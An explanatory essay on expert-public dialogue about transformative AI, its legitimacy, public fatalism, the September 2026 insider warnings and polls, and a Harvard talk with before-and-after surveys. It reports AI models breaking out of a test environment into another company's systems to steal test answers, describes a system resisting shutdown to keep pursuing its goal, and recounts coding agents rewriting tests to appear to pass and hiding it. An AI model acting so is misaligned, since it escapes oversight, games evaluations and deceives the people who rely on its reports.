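# How experts and citizens talk about transformative AI, and whether such dialogue makes its governance legitimate

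## What expert-public dialogue means and why legitimacy is at stake

Expert-public dialogue is an exchange in which specialists inform citizens, answer their questions and hear their judgments. Scientists have held such exchanges about vaccines, nuclear power and gene editing, and now hold them about artificial intelligence (AI). With AI, many of the specialists who warn the public also build the technology, and they disagree with one another about how dangerous it is and how soon the danger might come.

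Most of them are worried about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify without matching every ability of the human mind, as Our World in Data points out in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines it numerically, as software that raises the growth of the world economy to 20–30% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%.

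Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The usual account of how AI could cause such an outcome involves the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a powerful system to do what people want. A system might pursue the goal it was given in a harmful way that nobody foresaw. If people tried to switch it off, it would try to stop them, because it could not reach its goal once it was off. This would require neither malice nor self-awareness. How far real systems will behave like this is disputed, but there are early signs of trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

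People who expect all this soon speak of urgency because AI moves faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI companies also increasingly use AI to design the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and this could speed up progress further. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without the automated ones.

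Such dates shift considerably. Less than a year earlier, the same group had pushed its dates back, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, was saying "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Still, laws take so long to make that even a fair chance of 2027 is enough to make people feel hurried.

### Four ways of addressing the public

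Experts can inform the public, persuade it, consult it or deliberate with it. Organisers do not always make clear which they are offering, so it helps to compare how each would treat a single proposal, for example that companies should stop training stronger models until researchers know how to keep them safe.

In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause in AI development until alignment and security are in a much better state, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Amodei favours a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than Christiano and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls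 for AI Slowdown* (2026).

**Informing.** An expert who informs would explain what training is (the long and costly computation that produces a model) and what a pause would leave alone, such as the products people already use. She might explain that companies doubt any of them can slow down alone, because a rival would take the lead and nobody could check that the others had really stopped. She would also have to describe proposals accurately. For example, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan makes clear that they asked only for the means to slow down, should that ever become necessary, but the statement is easy to mistake for a call to pause. Citizens can change their own understanding here, but not the proposal. That understanding still matters, because people who lack it are badly placed to do anything more.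 Representative Ro Khanna has complained that AI leaders behave like a priesthood speaking Latin, as The Tribune reported in *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

**Persuading.** Christiano wants his listeners to support a pause, and Amodei wants them to oppose it. Both can be truthful, but a persuader still chooses a framing, meaning which aspects of the issue to emphasise. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele, a communication scholar, says that American conservatives increasingly speak of "energy independence" where others speak of climate change, though the policies are the same. A campaigner could likewise present a pause as job protection to one audience and as national security to another. Citizens can change their minds and then their votes, but they can only accept or reject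 the proposal, not amend it.

**Consulting** means that an official or a company asks people what they think and then decides. A poll is the most limited form. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found strong support among Americans for slowing AI development and for banning some systems, especially among people with less trust in AI companies. A minister who reads this learns that a pause might be popular, but not how long people would want it to last or what they would give up for it, unless the poll asked. Citizens can influence the decision through their answers, but the body that consults them chooses the questions and makes the final decision.

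In **deliberation**, people weigh evidence and reasons together before they judge. They usually do this in a minipublic, a group of citizens chosen to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and deliberate on it. Organisers normally choose members by lottery, called sortition, and usually adjust the selection so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes the method, says a lottery is practical because AI affects everybody but not everybody can take part in every decision. One type of minipublic, the citizens' assembly, meets over several days and writes joint recommendations. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion.

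A minipublic on the pause would hear and question both Christiano and Amodei. It might then recommend something that neither had proposed, such as a six-month pause that starts only once inspectors can verify it abroad. Its members can therefore change the proposal, each other's minds and possibly the experts' minds. Their recommendations can change the law only if somebody with power has promised to act on them.

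### The deficit model

Scientists who set out to inform the public have often assumed that people disagree with them because they lack facts, and will agree once they have them. Scholars call this the deficit model. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) connects the model's influence to work that Jon Miller began in the 1980s. Miller defined scientific literacy as a grasp of basic terms, how research proceeds and the policy issues around it, and by that definition most American adults were scientifically illiterate. The obvious remedy seemed to be to teach them, in the hope that, as one writer put it, "to know science is to love it."

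People mostly do not respond to information as the deficit model assumes. They interpret new facts according to what they already value and whom they trust, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and on a contested issue more information can divide them further. Scheufele considers the model thoroughly discredited. Simis and colleagues are more careful and probably closer to the truth. They argue that knowledge does go along with support for science on some issues, but often matters less than trust and prior leanings. That makes the deficit model more incomplete than false. They think it survives partly because scientists learn to follow evidence and expect everyone else to do the same, and partly because a single remedy for everyone appeals to policymakers.

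Other critics object on democratic grounds. Nerlich (2017) points out that thinking only about moving knowledge from expert to layperson overlooks what the layperson may already know. Meyer objects to the roles themselves, because a teacher may assume that pupils lack knowledge, but citizens facing a practical political question are not the experts' pupils. Better framing does not answer this objection, since a campaigner who has learned to present the pause as job protection is still telling people what to conclude.

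In 2023 a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Scheufele teaches, applied the democratic objection to AI in an article for The Conversation. The group argued that engineers can say what AI is able to do, but that how societies should use it is a question of values and fairness that only a broad public debate can answer. As a warning, it cited the Asilomar conference in California in the 1970s, where scientists and policymakers met to settle the future of recombinant DNA research with almost no public involvement. The group suggests that wider participation would have put cost and access on the agenda, and that today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease might then have been affordable. That is speculative, and drug prices have many other causes. It is easier to accept the narrower point that specialists tend to miss questions that do not affect their own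 lives.

The argument applies, at least in part, to a pause. A specialist can judge better than a bus driver how likely a stronger model is to escape control, but has no special standing to decide how many years of delayed medicines it would be worth to lower that risk.

In the Wisconsin group's 2020 survey, 64.6% of American adults thought that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed surveys by researchers at the same university, covering 7,066 adults in September and October 2025. Of these adults, 89.1% wanted science events to teach them how science works and 77.7% wanted to voice ethical or societal concerns there, but only 47.7% wanted a chance to change scientists' minds about the ethics of their research. Only 38.4% thought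 that events should let "people like me" tell scientists to stay out of certain areas, while 51.3% wanted events to give "the public" a say about stopping research that crosses moral boundaries. Some people may trust a collective voice more than their own, but the two questions differ in other ways as well, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Only 40.8% agreed that scientists value hearing views that might change their minds about the ethics of their field.

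### Being right and being entitled to decide

Suppose a government paused AI training on the private advice of a dozen specialists. Even if the specialists were right, an engineer who lost her job over it might ask why she should put up with the decision. She would be asking whether it was legitimate, meaning whether people, including those who disagree, have reason to accept it as rightly made.

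Political scientists usually judge legitimacy by who takes part (input), how fairly the process runs (throughput) and how good the results are (output). Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, took input and output from earlier work on the European Union, where input meant participation and representation, and output meant policies that solve people's problems. She added throughput, which covers whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens can see what is going on, whether outside groups get a hearing and whether the process works. A pause that specialists agreed on privately might do very well on output but badly on input and throughput.

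Scholars often assume that good results can make up for thin participation, or the reverse, but process seems to work differently. According to *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019), a good process cannot make up for bad results or the absence of citizens, while a bad process can cast doubt on both the results and the participation. Existential risk adds another difficulty, because the results of governance may never be visible. If a pause prevents a catastrophe, the world afterwards looks just like one in which no catastrophe was coming. Defenders of the pause therefore cannot simply point to its results, and have to rely more on who took part and how.

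The philosopher David Estlund argues that being correct does not by itself give experts the right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, few people would conclude that they may impose it on everyone else, and the argument is no better for economists. Estlund thinks that expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including people who are mistaken about the issue itself. He also argues, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, that if a decision were legitimate only when correct, everyone who thought it wrong would also deny that it bound them. After a close vote, that could be nearly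 half the voters.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the debate, replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, seems a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of general acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan's reply has some force, since a majority bosses people too, as Estlund concedes in *On Bosses* (2006). But Estlund never denied that bosses can be legitimate, only that knowing best is enough to make them so.

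For AI, the dispute may not need to be settled in principle. The philosopher Fabienne Peter grants in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can ground authority, but adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no sufficiently robust expertise exists. AI looks very much like such an issue, since forecasts jump by years within a single year and the field is split over whether a pause is necessary or harmful.

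A legitimate decision should earn what political scientists call "losers' consent", meaning that people who did not get their way still accept the outcome. Research reviewed in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this consent depends less on the outcome than on whether the process seemed fair. In the paper's own experiment, 181 people received decisions about wages and hiring that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other participants' views, and hear the experiences behind them, rated the decisions as more legitimate. However, the experiment measured only how legitimate the decisions felt. A clever enough display might win acceptance for a decision that doesn't deserve it, so surveys of satisfied participants can only be part of the evidence for legitimacy.

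### Fatalism and its neighbours

None of this is much use if people are fatalistic, believing that the outcome is settled whatever anyone does. Philosophers mostly use "fatalism" for the more technical claim that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do (*Fatalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Psychologists use the word in a sense closer to ordinary speech. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines it as the belief that one's own actions have little or no effect on important outcomes. People who hold this belief strongly tend to plan little and make less effort.

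People who are pessimistic about AI may well think that a bad outcome can still be prevented. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, and only 17% expected a positive one. Yet 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate it. Since 42% and 65% total more than 100%, at least some respondents hold both views. Wanting more regulation does not prove that they believe it would work, but it suggests that they don't see the outcome as settled.

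Experts can blur this line without meaning to. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, but its headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits that condition.

Fear can come with or without fatalism. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily AI users worry about it, and that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want strict regulation. *Exploring Farmers' Climate Change Perceptions and Adaptation Intentions*, by researchers in Austria, describes a group of farmers it labels "climate change fatalists". These farmers felt strongly negative about the changing climate, but they planned no measures because they knew of none that would work or none that their small farms could afford. They lacked efficacy, the belief that an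 action would work and that one is able to take it.

Low salience is easily mistaken for fatalism because both can keep people away from a public meeting on AI. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them. A woman may think that AI is dangerous and that a pause would help, but still vote on rents and hospital waiting times. A vivid warning might bring her to the meeting, but it could easily make matters worse for a fatalist unless it also offers an action he believes would work.

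## AI researchers' public warnings in September 2026

In September 2026 AI researchers gave the public a vivid warning that offered little an ordinary person could act on. People were already uneasy about the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test produced their scores and then cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

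### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...". He added that many executives admit this fear in private but choose calmer words for the press.

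The post had more than 170 million views within ten days, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so far fewer people must have read it. Still, it was a huge audience for a little-known researcher, and others had said similar things before him. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements from the leading companies since 2023.

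The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, had made the public more receptive than it was to earlier warnings. He also thinks fear attracts attention. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, adds growing worry about jobs and data centres as a cause. These explanations are informed guesses that nobody has tested.

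Coxon's thread also tried to explain why people who believe all this keep building. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff have, but think nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. He called this a hubristic gamble "that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program), as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* His objection concerns legitimacy as well as danger, and it would hold even if Anthropic were right about the odds.

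He mainly urged other researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down. He said he was optimistic about coordination between American companies, but that preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. He didn't suggest anything for other readers to do. When Forlini's friend, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", Forlini could find no answer in the post. Other people on social media suggested calling their legislators.

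Coxon got the question himself a week later, in an informal online Q&A. He told people who felt disempowered that he did too, and that "a feeling of hopelessness about the future" was part of why he had resigned. He advised them to keep their eyes open and to press for more transparency into AI companies. He is not a fatalist by the definition used earlier, since he said in the same session that going slower could bring the risk down to zero. But his advice does little for other people's efficacy, because he didn't say whom to press or what more transparency would change.

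### Evan Hubinger's estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he considers the risk from present models low but fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic was trying its best, he wrote, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Neither researcher asked the public for anything in these statements.

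Hubinger's claim also differs from Coxon's, though the two are easy to confuse. Hubinger gave a probability for a period that runs to 2036, while Coxon gave no probability and spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away.

Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is a subjective probability. It expresses how strongly Hubinger believes this will happen, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, as there are for car crashes. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* notes that the estimate is Hubinger's own and not a company forecast, and that many researchers put the risk far lower or at zero.

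Hubinger does not seem to be an outlier either. The research group AI Impacts surveyed the field in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 18%. SMARTmania reports 1,489 respondents, about a tenth of the people AI Impacts had contacted. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and the question covered more outcomes than Hubinger's did.

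People at AI companies routinely trade estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people were learning for the first time that the people building AI make such estimates, and wanted to know why they were still building it.

### The interviews at frominside.ai

After Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, began publishing video interviews at frominside.ai. It recorded 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls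 ridiculously high. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* remarks that nobody would get into a lift that falls one time in ten, yet Nanda sounds moderate among these interviewees.

The speakers want different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, says that nobody would control a superintelligence and that people must not let one be created. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Irving wants the companies to act. He told Reuters that Amodei's call on 12 September for a slower pace was not enough, since a company could stop on its own. Nanda mostly explains that he stays because he believes his work reduces the risk and the companies would carry on without him. Punto Informatico fairly complains that the interviews offer no shared remedy. A viewer who believes all the speakers must still choose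 between a ban, a regulator and trust in the researchers who stay.

Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon, so the site is an attempt to persuade. It also admits that the speakers are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The videos therefore show that some well-placed people are very frightened, but not how common that fear is among their colleagues.

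### What Americans told pollsters

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon's post. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk that AI would destroy humanity almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. The total of 63% became the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). "Fear" overstates the result, because someone can rate a risk as moderate and hardly ever think about it.

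Blaze Media stresses how closely right and left agree. On each side, 17% chose "almost certain", but the three answers together total 61% on the right and 72% on the left. About one American in six is more pessimistic than Irving, who put the odds at a coin toss. Some of them may be real fatalists, while others probably picked the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI. Of all respondents, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

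Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* carries the Reuters report. Of the respondents, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Asked about slowing AI down, 55% said it would be good and 13% said it would be bad. 69% said they had followed news of the companies' own calls for a slowdown.

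The third poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a national survey of adults published on 30 September. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which makes another 73%. Because the question said "could potentially", people could express concern without thinking the threat was likely. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the danger Coxon and Hubinger had in mind.

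Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But the share who expected AI to do them more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, much the same as in March, before the break-in and before Coxon.

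### Did opinion move?

Reuters noted that the share of people who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Ipsos began asking in March.

Two polls can differ by chance alone, because each reaches different people. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, which for a share *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For September that is √(0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or about 1.4 points. Reuters does not give the size of the August sample, but if it was the same, the standard error for August is about 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 1.9 points. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by up to 3.8 points (1.96 standard errors) in 95 cases out of 100.

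The rise was 3 points, so it fails the test. If opinion had not changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 12% of the time. The margin for a difference between two polls is wider than the published 3-point margin for a single poll, which readers often use instead. A small real increase is still the best single guess, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If the August sample had included some 4,800 people, the same 3-point rise would just have passed.

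September's reading was the highest since March, but that adds little evidence of a rise, because one month has to be the highest even if the series fluctuates without a trend. Even if the rise were certain, it would be hard to attribute to Coxon, because Amodei's call for a slowdown and weeks of midterm campaigning, in which data centres were an issue, also came between the two polls.

Polls with different questions are even harder to compare. In July 2023 YouGov found that three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Plotting that figure with Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest that concern fell by 12 points over three years, while AI became much more capable, and then rose by 10 points in about two weeks. Almost certainly neither change happened. The same person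 can believe that AI *could eventually* threaten humanity, that the risk is low, and that the possibility is somewhat concerning. She would count as worried in YouGov's poll, not worried in Politico's and worried in Quinnipiac's.

The same goes for the 42% who were pessimistic in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey. That figure is close to Ipsos's 39%, but it concerns the next decade, while Ipsos asked about the present.

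Rewording a poll question doesn't always change the answers. In 2023 YouGov had to run a second poll to find out whether concern depended on its question's assumption that AI could end humanity. Without that assumption, concern hardly changed, with 18% of respondents very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

Measuring a trend requires one pollster to keep asking about the same thing, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* comes close to that. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A 19-point change is far too large to attribute to chance in samples of any normal size. "Americans are getting more worried" would be a poor summary, because nearly all of the increase is among liberals.

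### Is it marketing?

Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics usually accuse AI leaders of talking about doom to advertise how powerful their products are, to present themselves as the best people to look after the technology, or to invite regulation that would suit them. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which added to the suspicion.

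On a late-September question-and-answer page that Formosa Deportiva reposted, a Guardian reader asked whether the talk of apocalypse was meant to prepare the public for a crash in AI shares. The reporter replied that money trouble was perhaps why the companies wanted a slowdown, and that "doomy vibes" might also help a share offering. If warnings count as marketing both when they might raise share prices and when they might excuse a fall, it is hard to see what evidence could show that they aren't marketing.

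Coxon had expected the accusation and denied it in his post. Better evidence than the denial is that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn" his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. In the Palisade interviews, by contrast, Mary Phuong of DeepMind tells viewers that they should absolutely distrust her because the lab pays her.

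An employee's fear can be sincere and still add to his employer's valuation, so a speaker's demands are a better guide than his sincerity to whether the companies benefit. Coxon's thread asks for a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt both of his former employers, so it works poorly as advertising for them. The charge that warnings are marketing better fits executives who warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up AI development. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" in such warnings.

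The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt, but says that Coxon held it long before he joined either company and that a network of like-minded people helped him stage the resignation for maximum effect. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Lambert, by contrast, thinks that Coxon had no idea what was coming. If Goertzel is right, the public should see Coxon more as a campaigner than as a convert. Coxon could still be right about AI, but the popular story of a programmer frightened by his own work would be weaker evidence.

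### Is it speculation?

Another Guardian reader asked how AI would "actually kill me" and found the warnings too vague to take seriously. Coxon says in the thread that superhuman systems will hack anything and acquire real power, but doesn't explain how this would kill anyone. The reporter who answered the reader doubted that AI changes much about biological weapons, because inventing a deadly germ was never the main obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed botulism and anthrax around Tokyo but failed to kill many people.

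The same reporter said that the agents at Hugging Face had only done what they were told, which was to pass a test. But the alignment problem can arise even when a system does what it is told.

Forlini wanted documents, but Coxon published no emails and named no project that somebody could shut down. She thinks the result is more likely to be anxiety than change. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called his warning "vagueposting" and predicted that terrible policy would result. Coxon may have had no such documents to publish. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the corners it would have to cut later. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company is acting responsibly, unless, as he seems to think, joining the race is itself irresponsible.

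Since Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, the warnings have to rest on where the technology is heading. Coxon concedes that progress could stall but says it hasn't so far. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, July 2025) cited evidence that improvement had slowed, but that argument is weaker after a year that included the Navier–Stokes solution. It is much less clear that very capable systems would be uncontrollable. Outsiders are badly placed to judge, because the companies work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" and thought this made it reckless to ignore them.

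### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Brookings argued that AI is already causing more urgent harm, which researchers with limited resources should address first. The Guardian's reporter similarly argued that for a civilian in Gaza or Iran, the plausible way to be killed by AI is by a missile it directs, and that attention might be better focused on the people and companies in charge.

When asked whether mass unemployment was a more pressing threat, Coxon said it would be "a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence". That can only convince people who already accept his timeline. If superintelligence arrives twenty years later than he expects, a great many people will have lost their jobs in the meantime.

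A better reply would be that the two concerns often call for the same measures. The independent safety standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents support could cover a chatbot for teenagers as well as a system that designs its successor. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the fear of extinction and the anger about data centres as separate sources of opposition to the same technology, which would mean that one need not weaken the other. But legislators' time is limited, and some measures address only one of the concerns. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't help a family that loses a flat because of a faulty algorithm. Another Guardian reporter expects lawmakers to start with targeted rules on housing or on children's access to chatbots.

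## A book talk at Harvard with surveys before and after

The September pollsters questioned different people each time, so their figures cannot show how a warning changes any one person's mind. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) describe questioning the same people before and after they heard a warning at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, six months before Coxon's resignation.

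Greg Kestin teaches physics at Harvard and works on science education there. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The "It" in the title is superintelligence, which they want everyone to stop trying to build.

### The talk and the conversation

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He asked the audience to imagine mad scientists who breed very intelligent crabs and plan to let them run robots, factories and weapons. People might laugh at first, he said, but they should worry well before the crabs win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AI systems now have. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), the crabs stood for the way developers make AI. Training it is more like breeding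 an animal than designing a machine, so developers don't know what goes on inside it.

Soares next argued that training rewards something measurable that usually goes along with what people want but isn't the same thing. Evolution gave humans a sex drive because it led to children, and then humans invented contraception. He sees a similar gap in coding agents. When a user asks one to fix a program, it sometimes rewrites the tests so that the program appears to pass. If the user objects, it apologises, and sometimes does it again but hides it better. He expects such a gap to be deadly in a system far more capable than people.

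He proposes stopping the development of superintelligence while keeping self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots. He thinks governments could enforce this more easily than they limit nuclear weapons, because training depends on advanced chips with very fragile supply chains.

Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided, but Soares could answer each objection, and nobody on stage had the job of defending them.

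### The questions and the people who answered

Attendees scanned a QR code and answered the survey anonymously before and after the event. The first question was how likely they thought AI progress was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares took the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told attendees to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

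Given that assumption, someone who chose "above 95%" may still have expected governments to step in and prevent the disaster. Soares made the same point about his book, complaining that many people take the title to mean humanity is doomed even though it "starts with 'If.'"

The second question was how confident people were in their estimate, on a five-point scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". The third was whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed in 2023. A fourth question was about their occupation. Only the second survey included a question about how much they had heard about the subject before that day.

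About 180 people came to the talk. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and about 27 answered neither. Kestin and Soares matched 89 people who had answered both. Of those 89, 73 had at least a moderate amount of prior exposure to the subject, only four were undergraduates, and about half worked outside universities.

### How their estimates changed

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose ranges and Kestin and Soares converted each range to its midpoint. The smallest possible increase from 40–60% therefore counted as a move from 50% to 70%, and the median rose by that one step. The mean rose by only 6.4 points because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

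People who knew less about the subject moved more. The counts below follow from the percentages that Kestin and Soares published.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not published |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
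| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| All | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Among the 15 people with a little familiarity, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. With so few people, the true share moving up among similar newcomers could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The evidence is firmer for the trend across the whole table, where the rank correlation between familiarity and shift was −0.38. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more familiar person always shifted less, and 0 would mean no relation.

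None of the ten self-described experts moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, such as the one about language models and human goals. The result could also be chance, because even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard "a great deal", none of the ten would do so about 8% of the time. A simpler explanation for the whole trend is that people who already knew the arguments heard little new.

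Another problem is that people rated their familiarity after the event, so the talk may have influenced the rating. Someone who found it eye-opening might decide that she had known only "a little" before, while someone who was unimpressed might feel rather expert. This would produce some of the same pattern even if real knowledge made no difference.

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on the five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those with a little familiarity. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that they were updating their beliefs. They probably were, but people who accept a bad argument also become more confident, and an hour is a short time to become much surer about a question on which specialists disagree widely.

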